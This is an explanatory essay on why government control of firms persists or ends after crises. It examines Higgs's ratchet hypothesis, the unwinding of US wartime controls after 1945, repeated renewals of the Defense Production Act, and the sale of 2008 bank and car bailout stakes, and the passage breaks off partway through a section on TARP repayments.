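# What makes state control of firms persist, and what ends it

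## State control of firms and the ratchet hypothesis

State control of a firm is a government's power to decide or veto what the firm does. Governments usually acquire it quickly, for example when a war makes a shipyard too important to leave to its owners, a banking panic leaves the treasury as the only willing investor, or a security scare makes an ordinary supplier strategically important. Ministers usually promise to give the power back. Some do so within a few years, but others keep it for decades, and some governments keep a veto long after selling their last share.

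The best-known explanation for lasting state control is the ratchet hypothesis of Robert Higgs, an American economic historian. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that government power grows during a crisis and shrinks only partly afterwards. His claim concerns government as a whole, and most of the evidence for and against it concerns public spending, so applying it to a single firm takes some care.

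### Forms of control and how long they last

A government can control a firm in at least five ways, and each has its own way of ending.

| Form | What the government can do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of shares | Vote at shareholder meetings, collect dividends | Sale of the shares |
| Appointments | Choose or dismiss directors and managers | Surrender of the right to appoint |
| Legal orders | Direct output, prices or the use of materials | Repeal or expiry of the power |
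| Dependence on contracts | Set terms as the main customer | Other customers, or the end of the contract |
| Security rules | Bar foreign buyers, restrict exports, vet staff | Withdrawal of the rule |

Ownership and control often go together, but the financial crisis of 2008 left the United States with examples of each without the other. A federal regulator took over the running of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while private investors kept their common shares. The government also bought shares in nearly 600 banks, according to a Wall Street Journal count quoted in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs 2009). It left the existing managers in charge of almost all of these banks, since most of the shares it bought carried no ordinary vote.

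State control can therefore unwind, or end, in one row of the table but not in the others. For example, a government that sells its shares in a firm may keep vetting the firm's staff.

Persistence here means that control outlasts the need or the date the government gave for it. Two measures capture most of it. The first is the actual duration divided by the promised duration, so a government that promised two years of control and stayed for six has a ratio of three. The second is the share of powers given back. If officials took charge of prices, output, appointments, investment and foreign sales, and later kept only a veto over foreign sales, they gave back four of the five powers, or 80 per cent.

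Both measures have flaws. Many governments promise to give up control "when conditions allow", so there is no promised duration from which to calculate the ratio, and only the number of years can be reported. The count of powers gives a veto over a foreign buyer the same weight as the right to set output, though few managers would consider them equal. Still, using both measures separates cases that a single measure would confuse, such as a quick sale with a permanent veto attached and a slow but complete withdrawal.

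### Higgs's five phases

Higgs divides each crisis into five phases. In the normality before the crisis, government grows slowly because organised groups block most of one another's proposals. Expansion begins when a frightened public demands that officials "do something", without much idea of what. Groups stop opposing each other's proposals in return for getting their own, and plans that had gone unused for years become law in weeks. During maturity, officials run the emergency programmes, patch them where they fail and defend their budgets. Retrenchment comes when the danger fades and people tire of the burdens. In the new normality that follows, government resumes its growth from a higher level.

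The ratchet hypothesis requires that a crisis leave government power lastingly above the path it would otherwise have followed. Suppose, for illustration, that an index of government power stands at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year, so that without a crisis it would reach about 110 after five years. Instead, a war lifts it to 180, and by the fifth year peace has brought it down to 130. The government has given up 50 of the 80 points it gained, but the index is still 20 points above its earlier path. Those 20 points count as a ratchet only if the gap lasts. If the index is back on that path a decade later, the effect of the crisis was temporary.

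If Higgs is right, officials in a crisis choose to control firms, rather than raise taxes and buy what the government needs, partly because so little of the cost of control shows up in the budget. Citizens can see the cost of a war in their tax bills. They cannot easily see it in an order that sends steel to a tank factory at a fixed price, although tractor makers then go without steel and farmers without tractors. *The “Ratchet Effect” in the Growth of Government* (Tejera, Veron and Futerman, 2020) includes this hiding of costs among seven reasons for the ratchet that it draws from Higgs's 1987 book.

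Higgs argues that retrenchment is incomplete because some people have come to depend on the emergency for their living. He borrows the term "iron triangle" for a legislative committee, a government bureau and a set of private beneficiaries who all gain from the same programme. Political scientists call such a group a constituency, meaning people who defend an arrangement because their jobs, income or influence depend on it. Higgs adds that people fight harder to keep a benefit than to win it.

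One of his examples is the Emergency Fleet Corporation, which the US government created during the First World War to build merchant ships that would carry supplies to Europe. The corporation kept building ships after the armistice, and the Merchant Marine Act of 1920 then turned it into a government-owned shipping line with a slightly different name. Similarly, the War Finance Corporation, which had steered capital to war industries, moved into financing farm exports.

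Higgs also ranks the tools people use to make emergency gains in state power last. From weakest to strongest, they are new personnel, new policies, new agencies, new statutes and new court decisions. President Nixon set up the Federal Energy Office during the energy crisis of 1973. It gained a statutory basis as the Federal Energy Administration in 1974 and became the Department of Energy in 1977. On this ranking, a minister's informal say over who runs a firm should disappear sooner than a supervisory agency with its own law and staff.

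### Ideology and policy feedback

Ideology, which Higgs defines as a "somewhat coherent, rather comprehensive belief system about social relations", enters his argument twice. He treats it first as a precondition, because a crisis produces lasting growth in government only where people already look to the state first for rescue. Christopher Coyne, an economist who summarises the theory in the Mercatus Center's *The Research Program of Robert Higgs*, stresses that a crisis by itself is not enough. The same emergency might leave government unchanged in a different climate of opinion.

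Ideology is also a result of emergency programmes. People who have lived through one and believe it worked expect more from government the next time. They also stop noticing government intervention. Higgs recalls that the young men he knew in the 1950s thought of conscription much as they thought of drunk drivers, as a misfortune that might strike anybody, and that nearly all of them went without protest when they were called up.

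This process is an example of what political scientists call policy feedback, in which a policy changes interests and beliefs so that support for the policy itself rises or falls. Higgs mostly describes rising support, which comes from beneficiaries who organise and a public that grows used to the new arrangement. But his retrenchment phase depends on falling support, as the burdens of emergency rule wear out the public's patience. The theory gives no general rule for which effect will be stronger in a given case, so it is not enough to predict whether a particular firm will go back to its owners.

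### The displacement effect

Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had described a related pattern in British public spending in 1961. They saw spending as a series of plateaus separated by peaks, which came during wars and preparations for war. *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2010) describes the mechanism they proposed. In peacetime, the government spends less than it would like because voters will tolerate only so much tax. War raises that tolerance, which does not fall all the way back afterwards, and the government uses the extra revenue for programmes it had wanted but could not finance. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect.

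Peacock and Wiseman's displacement theory overlaps with Higgs's, but it is about public spending, which stays high after a crisis because people have got used to paying higher taxes. Higgs is mainly concerned with the state's authority over economic decisions, and he explains its growth through beliefs and organised interests. A government could keep its spending well above the pre-crisis level even if it handed back every factory it had seized.

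Later economists applied the idea to ordinary recessions instead of wars. Richard Bird argued in the early 1970s that spending plans adjust slowly when income falls, so the state's share of the economy rises in each slump and does not fall as far in the recovery. James Buchanan and Richard Wagner blamed politicians who run deficits in bad years and fail to run matching surpluses in good ones. These versions are easier to test because recessions are more common than great wars.

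### Objections from Sweden and from legal theory

The economist Tyler Cowen objects that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. He adds that many Western governments were already growing before 1914, and that they grew much more in the 1970s, after a calm and prosperous decade.

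Bryan Caplan, another economist, had believed Higgs for more than ten years until he read this. He then looked at the Swedish budget and reported on Econlib (2014) that the Second World War raised government's share of national product by 25 percentage points in Sweden, even though Sweden stayed out of the fighting, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen replied in the comments that this further weakened Higgs's case, because the spike had not moved Sweden off its long-run trend. Caplan answered that the trend steepened in the 1930s and that spending fell only part of the way back after the war.

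Cowen has the stronger argument on the narrow point. A ratchet needs a lasting gap, and a spike that returns to trend leaves none. Caplan shows that neutral Sweden went through a fiscal crisis, but the theory needs more than that, and the bend he sees in the trend depends a good deal on the starting year. The objection about growth before 1914 is weaker. Higgs assumes that government grows in normal times too, so earlier growth limits how much crises can explain but doesn't contradict him. Don Boudreaux, also commenting on Econlib, read the theory in this looser way, with crises as a major trigger of growth but not a necessary one.

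Cowen (2021) offers a partial explanation in *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?*, arguing that large institutions of any kind need communications and organisation that became available only in the late nineteenth century, and that big government was one result. He also doubts that ideology can be the final cause. In a passage that Econlib (2012) reproduces, he grants that the explanation from ideology has merit but says that ideologies stem partly from wider social conditions, and that intellectuals changed theirs partly because they saw a benefit in promoting larger government.

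Warren Samuels, an economist who studied the legal foundations of markets, argued that Higgs relies on a particular ideological view of law and the economy, misunderstands how far command and control already extends, and neglects rival explanations. The second criticism rests on the idea that courts and legislatures decide who may command whom even in quiet times. For example, an owner can shut a plant because the state enforces the owner's property right against the workers. On this view, a wartime order transfers command from one party to another, and calling it an intrusion into a free market is not neutral.

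Samuels's point does not refute the ratchet, but it affects how to measure it, because there is no neutral level of state control against which to count the powers a government has returned. A practical remedy is to use the firm's legal position just before the crisis as the baseline, without claiming that this position was natural or free. As for rival explanations, Higgs says in the 1987 book that the growth of government has more than one cause.

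Higgs answered his critics most fully in *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network, 2008). He complained that economists had mistaken his claim about the scope and power of government for a claim about spending, and had then rejected it when spending fell back. He pointed to a passage in Godfrey Hodgson's biography of Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. It describes how war service gave a generation of educated Americans a taste for power and a set of contacts that they carried back to their law offices and classrooms, effects that no time series would record. In a text from the Independent Institute, Higgs also denies that the federal government simply relinquished its new powers after the Second World War.

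The reply is fair, but once the ratchet includes attitudes and friendships, it is hard to name an observation that would count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis is worth keeping if it covers only powers that can be listed, such as a statute still in force or an agency that still has its staff.

### What the statistical tests found

Durevall and Henrekson carried out one of the longest tests, with 207 years of Swedish data and 177 years of British data. They measured how far income per head stood above or below its trend each year, and asked how the government's share of the economy responded. In simplified form, leaving out the lags:

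spending share = constant + *a* × (income above trend) + *b* × (income below trend)

If governments spend relatively more in slumps and relatively less in booms, both *a* and *b* are negative. For a ratchet, *b* must also be larger than *a* in absolute value, so that slumps raise the share by more than booms lower it.

Durevall and Henrekson found no consistent ratchet pattern. Sweden showed no significant asymmetry in any period. Britain showed some between the wars, in a small sample, and again after 1948. The later British asymmetry was large enough to account for about 70 per cent of the growth in the spending share between 1948 and 1984, but it came from rapid rises in good years, the opposite of what Bird or Buchanan and Wagner proposed. They conclude that the ratchet is not a general cause of government growth.

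The test is weaker evidence about Higgs's hypothesis than the conclusion suggests. The samples skip the years from 1914 to 1922, and the equations use special variables to absorb the effects of the Second World War. Both choices make sense for a study of business cycles, but they remove the two episodes on which Higgs built most of his case.

Randall Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, included wars in his study of US federal spending since 1800 and saw apparent ratchets at the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After he allowed for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the last, only the First World War and the Depression remained clearly identifiable, and they coincided with a major change in underlying growth. That fits Higgs's idea that a crisis needs the right ideological setting,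 but it fits equally well with a slower cause that happened to arrive at the same time. Gordon Tullock, in Econlib's *Government Spending*, similarly objects that Peacock and Wiseman's theory can explain neither the long stability of American spending before 1929 nor its steady growth after 1953.

Evidence for a ratchet after the Second World War is stronger when researchers look at what the US government spent money on. Roel Beetsma and colleagues found that cuts in defence spending after the war raised federal transfers to households by more than the earlier build-up had reduced them. Transfers rose from about 1.1 per cent of national product in 1944 to 5.35 per cent in 1946. *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2024) confirms the effect and finds that booms strengthen it.

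Outside the United States and Britain, the evidence is thin. Tejera and colleagues could not confirm a ratchet in Argentine public spending between 1961 and 2009. Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, examined 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and found that crises mostly had no significant effect on the size or scope of government. Inflation and currency crises even tended to reduce regulation. O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, studied all wars between 1965 and 2010 and found the result closest to Higgs's real claim. Wars permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government.

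### Why total spending says little about a single firm

If the scope of government can grow while its size stays the same, spending is a poor proxy for control. A legal order costs the treasury almost nothing, as does a golden share, a special share that lets a government veto specified decisions whatever its economic stake. A profitable state company may even reduce the deficit. In all these cases, a government can control a firm for thirty years without visibly changing the spending share.

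Public spending can also rise without any change in state control of firms. Granese and colleagues measure the American ratchet after 1945 in taxes and household transfers, which would look the same whether the government had returned every plant or kept them all. Durevall and Henrekson find that the age structure of the population explains much of the recent movement in Swedish and British spending. Age structure affects spending on pensions and schools, which doesn't determine who controls firms.

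National measures also hide differences between firms by averaging them. A government that releases forty firms and keeps two has mostly retrenched by these measures, but the two may be the ones that matter. The reasons for keeping them will be particular to each firm, such as a secret process, a loyal workforce in a marginal district, or a dividend that the finance ministry has already committed. The statistics can show whether states tend to grow after crises, but explaining why one firm went back to its owners and another did not requires looking at what the people controlling each firm stood to gain and lose.

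### A release condition

The following condition collects those gains and losses. It is a summary device, a way to keep the mechanisms in order, and nobody has tested it as a theory. The holder of control lets go when

sale proceeds + upkeep saved + political credit > income forgone + influence forgone + transition risk

and no veto player blocks the change. A veto player is a person or body whose consent the change requires, such as a second chamber, a coalition partner or a court. Transition risk covers whatever might go wrong in the handover, from a failed share sale to a leak of secrets.

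Suppose a government owns a shipyard and a buyer offers 40 for it (all values are invented and in millions). Selling would also save the state 15 in subsidies and repairs, and ministers value the credit for keeping their promise at 5, so the total gain is 60. The state would lose 20 in future dividends and 25 in influence over naval work, and it values the risk of a botched handover at 10, so the total loss is 55. Selling is therefore worth 5 more than keeping the yard, but the yard will stay with the state if the coalition partner represents the port and refuses its consent.

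Sale proceeds and forgone income partly cancel, because a buyer pays for the firm's future income. A sale therefore makes financial sense mainly when the buyer expects to run the firm better than the state does, or when the government needs cash now and cares less about later dividends. Ministries within the state also have different interests. The finance ministry receives the proceeds while the defence ministry loses influence over the firm, and the outcome depends on which has more power in cabinet.

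Unlike an owner, a government that holds only a veto over a firm has nothing to sell and almost no upkeep to save. Its only incentive to release the firm is political credit, and even a little influence can be worth more to it than that. For this reason, powers that cost little to maintain may well outlast expensive ones. The veto players can normally prevent release by refusing to act, but if a sunset clause makes a power lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, the same refusal ends the control.

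## Dismantling American wartime controls after 1945

The United States ended most of its Second World War controls over industry within about fifteen months of Japan's surrender. It lifted some within days, but it kept the synthetic rubber plants for ten years and still owns several ammunition factories. All these controls arose from the same emergency, so comparing how long they lasted helps show what ends state control.

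### How far control went

The War Production Board, which President Roosevelt set up in January 1942, decided which factories got materials. At first it used priority ratings, and suppliers had to fill rated orders before unrated ones. But the armed services gave out so many top ratings that the ratings no longer determined which order came first. From 1943, the board allocated steel, copper and aluminium directly under its Controlled Materials Plan. Each agency stated how much it needed for the coming quarter, and the board divided the expected supply among the agencies, which passed their shares down to contractors and subcontractors. The board also limited or stopped production of civilian goods, including passenger cars from February 1942. In all, it oversaw about $185 billion of war production.

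In April 1942 the Office of Price Administration froze most prices at the highest level each seller had charged that March. It also rationed goods such as meat, sugar and petrol through more than 5,000 local boards, staffed mostly by volunteers.

The government also came to own factories. It paid for about $17 billion of the roughly $26 billion invested in manufacturing plant during the war. The Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the government's main lending agency, put about $7 billion into some 2,300 projects. It usually owned the plant and leased it to a private company, often with an option to buy. By 1945 it held nearly all of the country's capacity to make synthetic rubber, about 90 per cent of its magnesium capacity and more than half of that for aluminium.

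Seizure was the most drastic form of control. Roosevelt and his successor, Harry Truman, took over firms several dozen times, mostly to end or prevent strikes. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he defied a government order on union membership. But few seizures changed day-to-day work much. An official took formal charge and imposed the disputed labour terms, while the existing managers usually kept running the business.

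### Production orders and price control

The government lifted production orders first. On 20 August 1945, less than a week after Japan announced its surrender, the War Production Board revoked about 200 of them. It ended the Controlled Materials Plan on 30 September and closed on 3 November, leaving a smaller agency to handle the remaining shortages. The board had lifted its limits on construction in October, but builders then used scarce materials for shops and offices, so in March 1946 the government restricted commercial building again to save materials for veterans' housing.

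Price control lasted longer. The Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 was due to expire on 30 June 1943, but Congress extended it a year at a time. In June 1946 Congress passed an extension so full of exceptions that Truman vetoed it, and the controls lapsed at the end of the month. Consumer prices rose by nearly 6 per cent in July. On 25 July Truman signed a revised law that revived price control but temporarily exempted meat and several other foods.

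When the government restored price controls on meat at the end of the summer, farmers held back their cattle and butchers ran out. Truman freed meat prices on 14 October. On 5 November the Republicans won both houses of Congress, and four days later he ended all remaining price and wage controls except those on rent, sugar and rice. Price control had lasted about 57 months, 3.4 times the 17 months originally promised. Most of the overrun was due to the war, which continued for two years after the first expiry date.

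The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 gave seized firms stronger legal protection. It required the government to return a plant within 60 days of restoring normal output, and it made the seizure power expire after hostilities ended. The last large holding was the soft-coal mines, which Truman seized during a strike in May 1946 and returned in June 1947. When he seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, he had no such statute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

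### Selling the plants

The government could revoke a wartime control order, but it had to find buyers for its factories. The Surplus Property Act of October 1944 gave officials a long list of aims for the sales, including a fair price for the taxpayer, help for small business and less monopoly. These aims conflicted, because the firm willing to pay the most was often the one already dominating the industry. For large plants, the Act required the selling agency to ask the attorney general whether a sale would harm competition.

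The government put competition first when it disposed of its wartime aluminium plants. The Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, had been the only American producer of new aluminium before the war, and it ran nearly all of the government's smelters during it. In March 1945 a federal appeals court found that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market, but postponed a remedy until the government had disposed of its plants.

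Officials cancelled Alcoa's leases in August 1945 and looked for other operators. Smelters need alumina, a refined ore, and the larger of the government's two alumina plants depended on Alcoa's patents. In January 1946 Alcoa agreed to license them free of charge. Reynolds Metals, which had entered the industry in 1941, and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser then each leased an alumina plant, smelters and rolling mills, which they later bought for roughly a third of the original cost. By the end of the decade Alcoa had about half of the country's smelting capacity, Reynolds about 30 per cent and Kaiser most of the rest.

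The government accepted the low price partly to create competitors to Alcoa, which might have paid more. But selling cheaply didn't always increase competition. In 1946 the government sold the Geneva steelworks in Utah, which had cost it about $200 million, for $47.5 million to United States Steel, already the country's largest steel producer.

The government took a decade to give up control of synthetic rubber. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90 per cent of American natural rubber, and the government spent some $700 million on about fifty plants, which rubber, oil and chemical companies operated. Once natural rubber returned after the war, private owners might have closed many of them. Congress did not want to depend on Asian plantations again, so the Rubber Act of 1948 kept the plants publicly owned and required manufacturers to use a minimum amount of synthetic rubber. Congress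 extended the Act's expiry date from 1950 to 1952 and then to 1954. The Korean War strengthened the case for waiting, as the price of natural rubber more than tripled in 1950.

By 1953 synthetic rubber had proved suitable for ordinary tyres, and companies were willing to buy the government's plants. Congress set up a commission to negotiate the sales. The sales would go ahead unless either house voted to disapprove them within a fixed period, so, as with a sunset clause, state control would end if Congress did nothing. Opponents complained that the large rubber and oil companies were getting the best plants, but they could not win a vote against the sales. In 1955 the government sold most of the plants for more than $250 million.

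### What made exit quick

Historians and participants offer several explanations for why the controls ended so quickly, including expiry dates, businessmen in government, impatient owners, angry consumers and the election of 1946. The controls that survived provide a test of each explanation.

| Control | Expiry date in law | Private party ready to take over | Main group gaining from control | Outcome |
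|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production orders | Yes | Manufacturers | Military buyers, until victory | Mostly gone by November 1945 |
| Price control | Yes | Sellers | Shoppers, until meat ran short | Mostly gone by November 1946 |
| Aluminium plants | No | Reynolds and Kaiser | None of any size | Private operation from 1946 |
| Synthetic rubber plants | Yes, renewed | Few before the 1950s | Defence planners | Sold from 1955 |
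| Rent control | Yes, renewed | Landlords | Sitting tenants | Federal control until 1953, still in force in parts of New York |
| Ammunition plants | No | None | The army | Several still state-owned |
| Atomic energy | No | None | The military and its scientists | Government monopoly from 1946 |

Expiry dates did less to end wartime controls than they first appear to have done. Congress kept renewing rent control and the rubber programme for years. Price control did lapse on its expiry date in June 1946, but only because the president and Congress could not agree on how to renew it, and they agreed within a month. An expiry date gives opponents a chance to end a control, but whether they can use it depends on how many people want the control to continue.

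The War Production Board's reliance on businessmen explains why its controls ended first. Several hundred of its executives were on loan from firms that still paid their salaries, while the government paid them a token dollar a year. They had careers to go back to, and the board's chairman, Julius Krug, wanted the orders gone quickly. The Office of Price Administration drew more on lawyers and economists, and its leaders argued for keeping controls until supply caught up with demand. Its controls lasted a year longer than the board's. But private contractors also ran the ammunition plants, and they had no reason to ask for an end to a profitable arrangement.

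Owners who wanted their firms back did much to end state control, but aluminium suggests that other companies could play the same role if they stood to profit. Reynolds and Kaiser had never owned those smelters, but both could make money from them. Nobody had a civilian use for a factory that filled artillery shells, so the army kept several as government-owned, contractor-operated sites. The atomic laboratories also had no former owner to return to, and Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission no expiry date.

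Rent control is the main exception. It lasted even though landlords were ready to set their own rents, because tenants outnumbered them and could see the saving every month. Much of the harm fell on people who could not find an apartment, and many of them did not know that rent control had contributed. Meat control was harder to sustain politically, because every shopper could see the empty counter. New York State took over rent control in 1950 and kept renewing its rent laws until 2019, when the legislature removed their expiry date.

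The 1946 election probably gets too much credit for ending wartime controls. Most production orders had ended more than a year earlier, and Truman freed meat prices before the vote. The result may well have persuaded him to give up the rest of the controls at once, since a Republican Congress was unlikely to renew them. Yet the same Congress extended rent control in 1947 and left the government's atomic monopoly in place.

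Overall, control ended quickly where a private party could take over and no large group still gained from it. This supports only part of Higgs's account. The constituencies he describes kept some controls alive, but the biggest emergency agencies disappeared even though they had thousands of employees and, in the case of price control, leaders who wanted to continue it.

### The return of priority powers in 1950

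The government regained the power to prioritise military orders within five years. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and in September Congress passed the Defense Production Act, whose original seven titles recreated much of the wartime system. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of the titles expire in 1953. These covered the requisition of property, price and wage ceilings, labour disputes, and consumer and property loans.

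Three titles of the Defense Production Act remain. Title I lets the president require firms to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III provides loans, guarantees and purchases to expand production, and the government used these powers in the early 1950s to enlarge the aluminium industry again. Title VII contains definitions and various smaller powers. Congress gave up the powers that most directly affected households and unions, and kept those that mainly burdened suppliers and customers whose orders were delayed.

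The Act has had a sunset clause from the start, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, or about one every seventeen months, and at least two lapses in the past forty years. The first lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned the Gulf War, during which President George H. W. Bush used other statutes to give military orders priority. The second lasted from October to November 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress restored the Act after both lapses.

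Congress has also widened the Act when renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* lists amendments that broadened the definition of national defence, brought energy under Title I and made firms in some foreign countries eligible for Title III money. The joint congressional committee originally set up to oversee the Act stopped work in 1977, according to Levin's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee. Presidents have since used the Act for vaccines and clean energy and, in 2023, to make AI developers report on their most powerful models.

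As the Defense Production Act serves more purposes, more people and firms benefit from it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. In October 2026, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money going to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention. The range of uses supports that description, although a subsidy gives the government less control over a firm than an order under Title I does.

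### Why the sunset clause stopped working

A sunset clause works best when legislators vote on the power alone. Suppose a senator, on her own scale of harm, rates a power at 3 and a government shutdown at 10. She votes against a bill that only renews the power. If the renewal is instead one clause in a law that keeps the government open, she votes for the law. The power still has an expiry date, but letting it lapse would now do more harm, by her estimate, than keeping it.

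Congress has recently extended the Defense Production Act in this way. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that a law of November 2025 moved the expiry date to 30 January 2026. The annual defence policy act then moved it to 30 September. A stopgap spending law next moved it to 11 December 2026, in a one-sentence clause between provisions on a food-aid programme and fees for chemical regulation (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed that law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, but the votes are weak evidence of what members thought of priority orders. In 1946, by contrast, price control had its own bill, and much of the country followed the debate.

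Expiry dates can still prompt a real review, as they did in 1953. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 30 September 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. Congress chose the stopgap instead.

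On 3 December 2026 the Act was in force, but most of its powers were due to expire on 11 December. *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (The Rio Times, 2026) reported that day that Congress had not yet passed another spending law. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap spending law lasting until February or March. Such a law could extend the Act again.

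If the Defense Production Act lapsed, four provisions would remain in force because the sunset clause does not cover them. One bars the president from using the Act to control wages or prices without approval from Congress. The others shield firms from legal claims for complying with orders, allow voluntary agreements between the government and industry, and let the government review foreign investment. In June 2026, President Trump relied on the voluntary agreements to address munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

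## Selling the stakes acquired in the 2008 bank and car rescues

In 2008 and 2009 the US government bought stakes in hundreds of banks, an insurer and two carmakers. By the end of 2014 it had sold every large stake except its holdings in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although no law had set a date for the sales. The British government rescued two big banks in the same crisis. It sold its last shares in one in 2017, and in the other only in 2025.

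### How the two governments became shareholders

AIG, a large American insurer, had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities. When those securities fell in value, AIG could not raise the cash its trading partners demanded. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion in return for a stake of almost 80 per cent, which a trust held for the Treasury.

In October 2008 Congress passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Under TARP's Capital Purchase Program, the Treasury put $205 billion into 707 banks, mostly by buying preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and which the bank can buy back. Citigroup needed more help than most, and in 2009 the Treasury swapped $25 billion of its preferred shares in the bank for ordinary shares, which gave it about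 34 per cent of the bank. A similar swap in January 2011 gave the Treasury 92 per cent of AIG.

General Motors and Chrysler ran short of cash in late 2008. The Treasury lent them money, financed their bankruptcies in 2009 and took shares in the reorganised companies in exchange for part of the debt. It also rescued Ally, formerly the lending arm of General Motors, because car buyers and dealers depended on its loans.

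Britain bought ordinary shares in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), renamed NatWest Group in 2020, and in Lloyds, which had taken over a failing rival. The table gives the official cash results for each rescue, in order of exit.

| Firm | Sum committed | Peak stake | Last share sale | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | $45bn | 34% | December 2010 | Gain of about $12bn |
| Chrysler | $12.5bn | About 10% | July 2011 | Loss of $1.3bn |
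| AIG | $182.3bn | 92% | December 2012 | Gain of $22.7bn |
| General Motors | $49.5bn | 60.8% | December 2013 | Loss of $10.5bn |
| Ally | $17.2bn | 74% | December 2014 | Gain of $2.4bn |
| Lloyds | £20.3bn | 43% | May 2017 | Gain of £0.9bn |
| RBS (NatWest) | £45.5bn | 84.4% | May 2025 | Loss of £10.5bn |

Official estimates differ most for AIG. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock* reports a gain of $22.7 billion, made up of $17.7 billion for the Federal Reserve and $5.0 billion for the Treasury. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) reports that AIG cost taxpayers $15 billion. Its figure covers only TARP money, so it leaves out the Federal Reserve's profit and the roughly 563 million shares that the Treasury received through the trust. At the average sale price of $31.18, those shares brought in about $17.5 billion, and without them the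 Treasury's gain becomes a loss of about $12.5 billion. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the budget office discounts later receipts.

Figures for the loss on the car rescues also vary. The Treasury lost a net $9.4 billion in cash on the three companies in the table, but the Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of helping the industry at $12 billion. The loss on General Motors alone exceeds $11 billion if it includes a claim against the old, bankrupt company, which the Treasury wrote off in 2014.

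The British loss looks much larger if only the share sales are counted. According to the UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest*, they raised £24.8 billion, £20.7 billion less than the rescue cost. The government also received £4.9 billion in dividends and £5.3 billion in fees and other payments, which reduced the loss to £10.5 billion. These figures exclude the interest the government paid on the money it borrowed for the rescue.

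### Rules and institutions that made selling easier

The Treasury's power to make new commitments under the 2008 Act ended in October 2010, and Congress did not renew it, although it has repeatedly renewed the Defense Production Act. The 2008 Act set no deadline for selling the investments the Treasury already held, and a recipient repaid the last TARP investment only in September 2023. The time limit kept the portfolio from growing, but it cannot explain why the Treasury sold its stakes.

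A stated policy of early sale did more to bring about the sales. In 2009 the Obama administration said that it was a reluctant shareholder, would leave daily management alone and would sell as soon as practicable. It voted its ordinary shares only on major matters such as the election of directors. Because it rarely used its influence, it gave up little by selling. SAN notes that the government has announced no such plan to sell the stake in the chipmaker Intel that it agreed to buy in 2025.

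Britain set up UK Financial Investments in November 2008 to hold its bank shares at arm's length from ministers. The company managed the shares as a commercial investor and advised on sales, though the chancellor made the final decision. This arrangement protected the banks from some political pressure and gave the government a team that knew how to sell shares. But the company held the RBS stake for almost seven years before the first sale, so an arm's-length body does not by itself end state ownership.

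Stock market listings let both governments sell their stakes in stages. The US Treasury sold its AIG shares in six public offerings, the largest of which raised about $20.7 billion in September 2012. It sold 7.7 billion Citigroup shares during 2010, about 5.3 billion of them gradually on the open market and the rest in a single public offering that December. *Research on Bank Bailouts and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, the economist Linus Wilson's summary of his papers, describes a simulation of the Treasury's original plan to sell all the Citigroup shares on the open market. Wilson assumed that the Treasury had 163 trading days, would sell at most 50 million shares a day and would not sell below its break-even price of $3.25 a share. Selling at that maximum rate would have taken 154 days, and he put the chance of missing the deadline at 17 per cent. In a separate study, he found little evidence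 that the early sales pushed down Citigroup's share price.

### Which banks left first

Banks could also start the exit themselves by buying back their preferred shares. The original terms generally barred repayment for three years, but Congress removed the wait in February 2009. The same law tightened limits on executive pay, barring bonuses for the most senior staff except for restricted stock worth up to a third of their annual pay. Earlier that month, the U.S. Treasury (2009) had proposed that executives gain full ownership of such stock as the company repaid the government. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Overview of the Executive Compensation Provisions* explains that the limits applied only while TARP aid was outstanding, so repaying it freed managers from them.

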